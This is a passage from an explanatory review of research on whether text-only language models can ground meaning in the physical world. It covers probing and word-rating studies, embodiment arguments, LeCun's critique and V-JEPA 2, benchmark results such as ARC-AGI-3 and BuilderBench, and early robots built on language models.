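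Gurnee and Tegmark tested an objection to their own result, that the model might represent only which country a city is in while the probe learns where the countries are. They left out whole countries when fitting the probe. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a city's true position than the city's own predicted position, so lower is better and 50% is chance. The error rose from 7% to 16%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has something like a map.

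A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track place or date, and report that simple interventions on these neurons suggest the model does use them. But location is an easy case, because encyclopedias and travel guides state it often. The map is also static and contains nothing about what happens when somebody pushes an object.

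### Colour and direction

Colour is harder to learn from text, because people rarely write down how similar two colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had named. Each sample has a position in a three-dimensional colour space, where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. The researchers compared this space with the activations of three small text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, for the colour words the speakers had used.

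In one test, Abdou and colleagues compared the similarities between the 18 most common colour words in language models with those in a human colour space. In both BERT and the human space, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. Overall agreement was statistically significant but modest, at around 0.24 for BERT, where 1 would mean that both rank every pair identically. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the agreement was no longer significant. The models grouped the colours roughly correctly, but did not consistently order them correctly within a group.

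Their other method was a probe that predicted a sample's position in colour space from the words people used for it. With BERT, the probe explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than one fitted to shuffled colours. With simple counts of which words appear near each other, the difference was 70 to 72 points, so a neural network was hardly needed to extract most of what the probe found.

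A model may not be able to apply the structure found inside it. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-only model can connect its words to a small world after seeing a few examples. For directions, the world was a grid of zeros containing a single 1. A 1 on the right-hand side meant "right", and a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". For colours, the world was the three numbers that computers use to store a colour. The prompt gave examples for some words, such as "north" and "east", and the test used others, such as "south" and "west".

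A model might do well at this simply because it has seen such tables online. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the world, so that "north" now meant what had been east and every other direction turned with it. Someone who is lost in the woods and gets told the wrong direction for north will still point to the opposite side for south. In a further version they scrambled the words at random, which destroyed the relations between them. The results for GPT-3 on words it had no examples for were:

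| Words tested | True world | Rotated world | Scrambled world | Random guess from the right set of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much worse in the scrambled ones. So it was using the relations between the words and had not just memorised where each one belongs. The much smaller GPT-2 models mostly stayed close to guessing on directions. GPT-3's 28% accuracy, against a chance level of 16%, still shows only a weak grasp of direction. Patel and Pavlick also report 64% on the first set when the model gets three guesses, but three different guesses out of six words would include the right one half the time by luck.

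The result still matters for Harnad's problem of how words get connected to things. It suggests that a model can learn from text how a set of words relate to each other, and that a few examples can then start to connect the whole set to what the words refer to. Grounding would then require only a small addition to a language model. However, the evidence is limited because the grids and colour codes were also text, and a 1 at the left of a row of zeros is very different from a cup at the left of a crowded table.

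### Comparing models' word ratings with people's

Probes test for particular facts, but researchers can also ask models and people the same questions about thousands of ordinary words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Participants rated, for example, how exciting a word is, how easy it is to picture, and how much they experience what it names, such as a flower, by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

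Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and 18 scales, and ran each model four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from text and images. Six of the scales were about the senses and five were about movements of body parts. The other seven covered things like emotion, size and how easy something is to picture, which aren't tied to a particular sense or movement.

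On most of the seven general scales, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5. The correlations for senses and movement were significantly weaker. These correlations are hard to interpret alone because people also disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model's ratings were less similar to one person's than two people's ratings were to each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

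| Model | Trained on | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also ran a test that combined the scales. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. The researchers computed which words were similar for each model and each person, then compared the models' results with people's. The OpenAI models' results matched people's only slightly less well on the senses than on the general scales, but far less well on movement. For the Google models, the match was much worse on both the senses and movement than on the general scales.

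This is the best evidence in this section that text leaves out some bodily experience. People seldom describe what their feet do when they kick a ball, because readers already know from experience. It also fits claim 2 better than the octopus thought experiment does, since it shows a partial loss that varies by area.

Adding images seemed to help. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training were closer to people on the scales related to vision. They were also closer on ease of picturing and on touch, which suggests that what a model learns from pictures can carry over to another sense. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of images. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it matched people on none of the six sensory scales. The stronger evidence that images helped is that the improvement was concentrated where one would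 expect it.

The prompts asked the models to estimate how people rate words, so a low score means a model predicted the average rating poorly. Someone could be bad at guessing how strongly others associate "swing" with the torso and still know how a swing works.

### Newer models, and what comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) ran a rating test similar to Xu and colleagues' on 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 751 nouns and 14 scales, among them colour, touch, sound and the body's own movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, while the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89. Larger models did better, and on this measure the gap between models and people has become fairly small.

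They got a very different result when they asked an open question. They gave each model 293 abstract words, such as "justice" or "theory", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that come to mind for each. Another program, which they had checked against human judges, sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and plain word associations. They compared how often each word drew each kind of answer from models and from people. No model exceeded a correlation of 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 other abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

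So the models can rate how strongly people connect a word with touch or emotion, but they don't draw on those connections in the same way when they answer freely. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found features that track the senses and social life. When they strengthened such a feature, the model produced more properties of that kind, so the information is there even though the model usually doesn't rely on it.

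These results don't fit neatly with the idea that the models fell short because they lack bodies. The models mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, although for different words. They fell short mostly on feelings and internal states, and gave too many word associations. Given the word "art", people may think of a feeling of awe, while a model seems more likely to offer a related word. Feelings do involve the body, so a defender of embodiment can also cite this result as support. But developers train chatbots to give tidy, informative answers, which might produce the same pattern. In the first experiment, part of the gap may also come from translation, because people responded to German words and the models to English translations.

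### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People who have never seen are the closest human comparison to a model that has learned about the visible world only from text. As Xu and colleagues note, studies have found that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour easiest to describe, so we would expect blind people to know it well if they learned about looks by remembering what others tell them. The pattern of mistakes suggested that the blind participants worked out an animal's appearance from what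 kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Two years later, Kim, Bedny and colleagues reported in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but understood just as well why things have the colours they do. They expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, and two cars not to, and could extend this reasoning to invented objects.

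These findings suggest that a learner can reason about a thing without having sensed it. Language and inference can provide much of what a blind person would otherwise learn by sight. A language model is also trained on far more description than any blind person hears in a lifetime. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A model is therefore likely to be best at the arbitrary facts on which the blind participants did worst.

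The comparison with people blind from birth has a serious limit, though, because they still have their other senses. They peel bananas, stroke cats, bump into tables and talk with others in the same room. Their case shows that a learner can do without one sense when it has the rest, but not what happens when it has none. It also has little bearing on movement, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were least like people, because blind people have as much experience of moving as anyone else.

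### Can a model's words refer to things?

The experiments show that text contains a lot of structure, but they can't establish that a model's word "coconut" is about coconuts. Philosophers disagree about what that would require.

David Chalmers argued in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that thinking doesn't require sensing. He holds that a "pure thinker", a being with no senses, is possible and might, for instance, do mathematics. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think or understand. The argument gives no positive reason to believe that a language model does think. It also leaves open the harder question of whether a being without senses can think about physical objects, since it may be good at arithmetic and still be unable to do so.

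In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because it carries that information. Probes are evidence for the first condition, and training on human feedback might meet the second. For example, if a model puts Lyon north of Paris, people mark the answer down, and training favours internal states that track Lyon's actual location. They add that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

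It is doubtful that human feedback connects a model's state to the world. People reward answers that seem right to them, so the state may come to track what raters believe about Lyon rather than the facts about Lyon. Those beliefs mostly match the facts where raters are well informed. They differ where people are confidently wrong, and in physical skills, which people often can't judge from a written description.

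### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan think their argument holds whichever side is right about what text can teach. They argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body, and they define grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on a reality outside the symbols. Their definition of intelligence has four parts. They say that prediction needs no grounding, since language models already predict text very well, but that the other three parts need it. An agent can have a goal only if some states of its environment are better than others. It can learn what causes what only if its actions have consistent effects, and it can improve with experience only if something outside it shows whether it has succeeded.

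A computer can supply all of this. When a coding agent changes a line and the program crashes, the crash doesn't depend on what the agent predicted. This is a good answer to the claim that only physical objects can correct a learner's mistakes, but it makes grounding rather easy to achieve. An agent grounded in software has learned about software, but its word "slippery" may still not be connected to anything. The examples also come from different systems, such as a program that learned Go by playing and a language model that predicts text, while the argument needs one agent with all four abilities across many subjects.

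They make two concessions that matter more than the definition. They expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. They also accept that learning physical intuition without a body, though possible, would be extremely inefficient. So they disagree with the other side mostly about what is possible in principle.

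### The case that a body is necessary

Paolo and colleagues argue that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can achieve true understanding. They attribute language models' false statements to a lack of care about the truth. A model's weights don't change when it is wrong, and it has nothing at stake. They also argue that an agent needs a body to learn affordances, the actions an object makes possible, such as sitting on a chair or drinking from a glass.

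Much of this is about continuous learning, which does not require a body. A program could learn continuously by updating itself after every conversation. Paolo and colleagues also define embodiment very broadly. They count anything that perceives its environment, interacts with it and adapts by learning from it, including an intelligent router that learns from network traffic. They even say that future personal assistants built on language models could be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". By that standard, the agent that Ma and Narayanan describe as having no body counts as embodied, and the two sides hardly disagree.

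Tan and Jaiswal (2023) point out in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a sentence is one person's interpretation of a scene and leaves most of it out. Their example is judging whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, where any explanation ultimately rests on other people having safely eaten bananas of a similar colour. That is true, but it shows only that somebody needed a body. The learner can still use what other people found out by eating, as most readers of a cookbook do.

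They also argue that researchers won't believe in AGI until a system has controlled a robot successfully in the real world for a long time. They may be right about what would convince researchers, but a system could have an ability before anyone was convinced of it.

Fellous and colleagues rely mainly on the fact that every agreed example of intelligence has a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* calls the human case a sample of one. A test is therefore needed to separate what any general intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. For embodiment, a useful test would be a task that a system without bodily experience keeps failing, however much text, video and digital practice it gets. Fellous and colleagues don't name such a task, but they suggest looking at what people know about actions and perceptions and can't put into words.

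The word ratings support the same conclusion, since the older models' ratings differed most from people's on movement. But GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5 without ever having moved anything, so the gap can narrow. The remaining question is largely how much data a system needs to learn about the physical world if it can't act in it. Yann LeCun focuses on this question when he compares the data a young child takes in with the text a model is trained on.

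## The argument that language models are a dead end, 2022 to 2026

Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of language models, helped create the technology behind them. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, and later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to start AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to language models. The company raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

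LeCun first set out the alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarises it and lists what AI still lacks, including household robots, fully self-driving cars and assistants that can plan complex sequences of actions. LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined this as a system that uses the current state of the world and an imagined action to predict the resulting state.

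A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the one that gets it closest to its goal. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal at the next level down, where the choice is between a taxi and a train, and a lower level covers how to get down to the street.

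LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported. He is arguing for the serious version of claim 4, that the method has a ceiling, and he supports it with claim 2, that language models do not understand physical things. He thinks a machine could learn most of what it needs by watching, so he is not making claim 3, that advanced AI needs embodied learning, although people often cite him for it.

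### The child and the text

LeCun's most popular argument compares the data a child takes in with the data used to train a language model. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A person reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the child's 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes per second. That comes to about 1,100 terabytes, over 50 times as much as the text.

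The difference depends heavily on the assumptions. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checked the optic nerve figure against another estimate, which came to about 2 megabytes per second for both eyes, a tenth of LeCun's number. Training sets have also grown. With the lower rate and a larger training set, the calculation is:

- Text: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes.
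- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes.

On the newer figures, a four-year-old has seen twice as much data as a language model, down from 50 times as much. In 2024 LeCun said that a child overtakes a language model after 300 hours of seeing, but it now takes more than 8,000 hours, or a little over two years. He has also made a more modest claim, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that a four-year-old has seen "as much data as the biggest LLM".

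A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes by this count and learns almost nothing. "Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview" suggests that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower. LeCun's answer, recorded by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. The network learns by predicting one part of its data from the rest, which it couldn't do if each video frame were unrelated to the one before. He is right, and this is a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't mean that 115 terabytes of video contain more knowledge than 60 terabytes of text.

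The argument also doesn't easily explain why children learn so much faster than models trained on video. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so it is easy to train a model on more than a child has seen. His own team has trained one on over a million hours, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and it has learned far less about kitchens than a four-year-old has. So a child's advantage can't come just from the amount of visual data. It may come from choosing what to look at and touch, or from a brain that evolution has prepared for this kind of learning.

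People blind from birth also pose a problem for this argument, because they receive none of those 115 terabytes and still learn how objects behave. LeCun replies that blind children learn by touch. That is plausible, but his calculation covers only data from the optic nerves, so he would need a separate estimate for touch.

LeCun told an IBM audience that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training only on text. Even if he is right, his claim no longer applies directly to most leading models, which also train on images and sometimes on video. To extend the argument to these models, he would have to show that they learn from images in the wrong way.

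### Errors that add up

In his Harvard slides, LeCun also calls autoregressive language models "doomed" because their errors accumulate, and says that only a major redesign could fix the problem. These models produce one token, add it to their input and then produce the next. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 4 times in 100,000.

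The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and a model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

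The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful because most tokens are easy to predict. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. The others mostly follow from grammar and the last few words. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are risky, with a 1% error rate each, and the model almost never gets the rest wrong. The whole answer is then correct about 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together on one benchmark, so this is an argument about how accuracy falls as answers get longer, not a forecast.

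Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Miranda proposes a two-state model in which a language model is either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 10% chance of recovering at each step when off track, then in the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time. Its chance of being on track is therefore about 91% after either 100 or 1,000 steps, compared with 37% after 100 steps without recovery.

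There was once a good reason to doubt that language models would recover from their own mistakes. In a 2023 forum debate, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a defender of LeCun's argument gave the example of a chatbot that plays chess and writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so a model trained only to imitate them has no examples of how to continue after one. It goes on as if the queen were gone, and its next moves make even less sense. The defender thought that fixing this would take an enormous collection of models' mistakes with corrections, which was unlikely ever to exist.

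Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

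The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors there were in a model's own past answers, the more it made at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, so in one way it understated the problem, because these models' error rate rose as they worked.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this. When a model practises on problems and training rewards correct final answers, it sees many of its own mistakes and gains from fixing them. Developers could therefore generate much of the data that the defender in the forum debate thought would never exist.

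Sinha and colleagues also show that the formula can support optimism. Even if a model never recovers from an error, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model could do tasks ten times as long.

Software around the model can catch errors too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. For each move, the system collected several answers from a language model and chose one by vote, and it finished without an error. With a 1% error rate per move and no voting, the chance of this would be practically zero. The method suits the puzzle because each step is tiny and has one right answer. Voting wouldn't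 help if the model lacked a fact it needed, because every answer would be wrong in the same way.

Some theorists still defend LeCun's conclusion. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how quickly the quality of long outputs falls, but it measures quality by the distance from a reference text and assumes that later tokens never reduce that distance. That assumption is reasonable for copying out a phone number, but it excludes the kind of recovery at the centre of the dispute, such as when a model working on a proof writes "that doesn't work" and tries something else.

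Compounding error has therefore failed as a general argument against language models. It remains a serious worry for tasks in which a single mistake can't be undone, including many physical tasks.

### Why predicting video is harder than predicting words

LeCun has a better argument about video, which also applies to multimodal models. A language model can make both "cup" and "mug" likely because it gives a probability to every token in a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. There is no such list for images. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 numbers, and no model can assign a separate probability to every possible image.

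One simple alternative is to have the network output a single picture and penalise the squared error in every pixel. Suppose a cup at the edge of a table is equally likely to fall or stay. The picture with the lowest expected penalty is the average of the two outcomes, with one half-transparent cup on the table and another on the floor. The network also has to predict details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the pattern of the foam on the coffee.

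In 2024 LeCun concluded that generative models, which predict the picture itself, do not work for images. That was too strong, because video generators avoid blurry predictions by producing one possible future at a time. His complaint about wasted effort still makes sense, since a generator has to draw details such as foam even when they don't matter.

His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing picture and not the picture itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how a version for video learns:

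1. Software takes a video clip and hides parts of it.
2. A network called the encoder turns what is left into lists of numbers, known as a representation.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives this representation and the positions of the hidden parts, and predicts the representation of those parts.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Training reduces the difference between its representation of the hidden parts and the prediction.

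Training minimises |P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)|, where x is the clip with parts missing, y is the complete clip, m is the positions of the missing parts, E is the encoder, E′ is the second copy of the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. This formula lets the encoder keep the position of the cup, which it can predict, and leave out the pattern of the foam.

However, if the encoder turned every clip into a list of zeros, the predictor would always be right and the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the second encoder's weights are set to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, instead of being trained directly. LeCun wrote of this family of methods in his slides that "we don't completely understand why it works". Leaving out detail can also cause problems, because a planner can only use what is in the representation. If the encoder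 drops the hairline crack in a jug along with the foam, the planner can't take the crack into account.

### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 with LeCun as a co-author, is the best available test of his proposal. The team first trained an encoder with about 1 billion weights on over a million hours of internet video, without giving it any information about actions.

The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included the arm's movements but no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next image from the current image, the arm's position and a possible movement.

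To use it, the researchers give the robot a photograph of the goal, such as the cup in the right place. The software samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each, and refines the ones whose results come closest to the goal. The robot makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again. With 800 samples and 10 rounds of refinement, each movement takes about 16 seconds to compute.

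The team tested the model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned to copy demonstrations. Octo had trained on over a million recorded robot movements, and the team trained it further on the full dataset from which their own 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
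| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The model did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, so these percentages are rough. Its advantage over Octo is still large on most tasks. In one lab, the team also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Planning took four minutes per movement, and the robot never picked up and placed either object. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is a poor way to plan. However, the team was the first to try Cosmos for robot control, and other researchers may get better results with it.

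This result matters for claim 3 because over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data were enough for a robot to handle objects in a lab it had never been in. People controlled the arms that produced the robot data, so the model had hardly any experience of its own. It still needed a small amount of data linking movements to results, which fits the earlier point that ordinary video doesn't reveal what an action causes.

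The tasks were also very simple. For picking up and placing, the researchers had to supply two photographs of intermediate stages as well as one of the goal. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues report that the model's predictions get worse the further ahead it predicts, because each prediction builds on the last. LeCun criticizes the same compounding error in language models. His robot runs in a closed loop to limit the error, as coding agents do.

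The team also connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other models of its size on several tests. So even if LeCun is right about how to learn from video, developers could add his encoder to a language model without replacing the rest of it.

### Learning from one's own experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, raise a different objection to language models in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI that learns from human data is approaching the limits of what people already know, and that to go further, agents will have to learn from the results of their own actions. In their view, agents should learn over long periods rather than in short, separate conversations, and their rewards should be based on measurements from the environment,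 such as exam results or heart rate, and not only on a person's opinion of an answer.

Sutton goes further in interviews, arguing that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. If a model gives someone instructions for fixing a leaking tap and the tap keeps leaking, ordinary text training does not use that failure to correct the model.

In *BuilderBench*, Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about science. Copying experts works well for photography and writing, where the experts are good. It is less clear how copying could work in areas that people understand poorly, such as much of biology, where an agent would have to run its own experiments.

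This is a strong argument against pure imitation, but it doesn't show that a model needs a body, because software can supply the experience. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics is experience in their sense, and the developers of language models now do a lot of it. These models still mostly don't learn over the long term, because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

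The critics also disagree about the remedy. In his Harvard slides, LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning, which he says needs "insane amounts of trials", in favour of planning with a world model. Silver and Sutton rely mainly on reinforcement learning, so even if language models are a dead end, at least one of these alternatives may be too.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep learning boom, argues that the next step for AI is spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and reason about three-dimensional space. People use it to park a car, or to pour coffee without looking. In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she says current models are poor at estimating distances, mentally rotating objects and predicting simple physics. Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes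 from text, pictures or video. She wants such models to keep a scene consistent from every angle and to show how it changes when somebody acts in it.

Li's case supports claim 2 and, like LeCun's, doesn't depend on the learner having a body. But LeCun tells researchers to abandon generative models, whereas generating worlds is central to Li's approach. Her criticism describes what models could do at the time. It would point to a limit only if spatial skills stopped improving as multimodal models got more data and practice.

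### Has progress stopped?

The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that progress has stopped. In his 2024 slides, LeCun wrote that autoregressive language models are not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Two and a half years later, GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and agents based on language models routinely use tools.

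LeCun has narrowed his argument since 2024. In October 2026 he said that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. This may be true, but he took this position after the models had succeeded at things he had said they were bad at, which is a reason to be careful with the current list of things they can't do.

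ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can learn games without instructions by experimenting, an ability that matters more to his case than mathematics does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The score rose to 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's reasoning between turns. The same model produced both scores, so limited memory explains much of the apparent limit on its ability.

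With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

In one maze game, where Astra could also write and run code, it programmed a model of how the guards moved and then a tool that checked the model's predictions against what happened. The model of the guards is a world model by LeCun's own definition, because it predicts the next state from the current one and a possible action. Astra, a language model, built it during the game without a JEPA. But the games are much simpler than a kitchen. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, the game pauses while the player thinks, and objects never slip.

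BuilderBench, a test from researchers at Princeton and the Quebec AI institute Mila, is closer to the physical world. An agent has to build structures out of blocks with a simulated robot arm, and it can try several times. It reads the blocks' positions as text and can give high-level commands such as "pick up block 2 and place it here". Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the strongest models in early 2026. The agents that kept notes between attempts solved over 90% of the easy tasks on average. The best agent solved two of the 27 hard tasks, and nearly every other result was zero.

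One of the hard tasks is to build a T from three cubes, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is exactly above the edge of the lower one, and it falls off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then stick out 2.8 centimetres from the middle, which is enough to support both upper cubes. Claude Opus 4.6 kept putting a cube back in the place it had just fallen from. Its notes listed "angling" as a possible but unlikely solution, and it never tried it.

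In another task, two cubes have to end up in mid-air, one above the other. A person might stack them, grip both and lift. The model guessed that there must be an invisible support, although the cubes had dropped to the ground in its first attempt. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) reports that the agents nearly always chose actions meant to solve the task immediately, and hardly ever did something just to see what would happen. The models had presumably learned Newton's laws from text, but they lacked the habit of experimenting.

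In the same study, language models did better than algorithms that learned only from simulated physical experience, which counts against taking this result as proof that a machine needs embodied learning. The researchers trained seven reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch in the simulator, without any human text. These algorithms struggled with some of the tasks that were easy for language models, and none had any success once the structures became more complex.

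The study has other limits. The researchers ran each agent only once per task, allowed it at most three attempts and gave it no pictures. The models they tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which did experiment in ARC-AGI-3. Astra's success there shows that a language model can learn to explore, though not that Astra could build the T.

LeCun's remaining evidence is about robots. In October 2026 he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without any training. He also said that there are still no fully autonomous cars, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. His older example was a 10-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher within minutes. These are good tests of the second standard for advanced AI, which is doing everything a person can do, including physical tasks.

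Robots' failure to match a 10-year-old's abilities is limited evidence against language models in particular. Engineers have worked on robots and self-driving cars for decades with many methods that don't involve language, and those methods haven't produced such abilities either. V-JEPA 2, for example, can't clear a table. To find out whether language models are a dead end for physical work, researchers have to use them in robots and test how much they help.

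## Robots trained on top of language models, 2022 to 2026

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a system in which researchers at Google connected a language model to a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot already had a list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. The language model only chose which skill came next and did not control the motors.

A language model alone is bad at this job because it doesn't know what is in the room. If someone spills coffee, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. SayCan therefore multiplied two numbers for every skill:

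- The first was the probability that the language model gave to the skill's description as the next step of a written plan.
- The second was an estimate of how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. It came from a value function, a network trained on robots' attempts at that skill.

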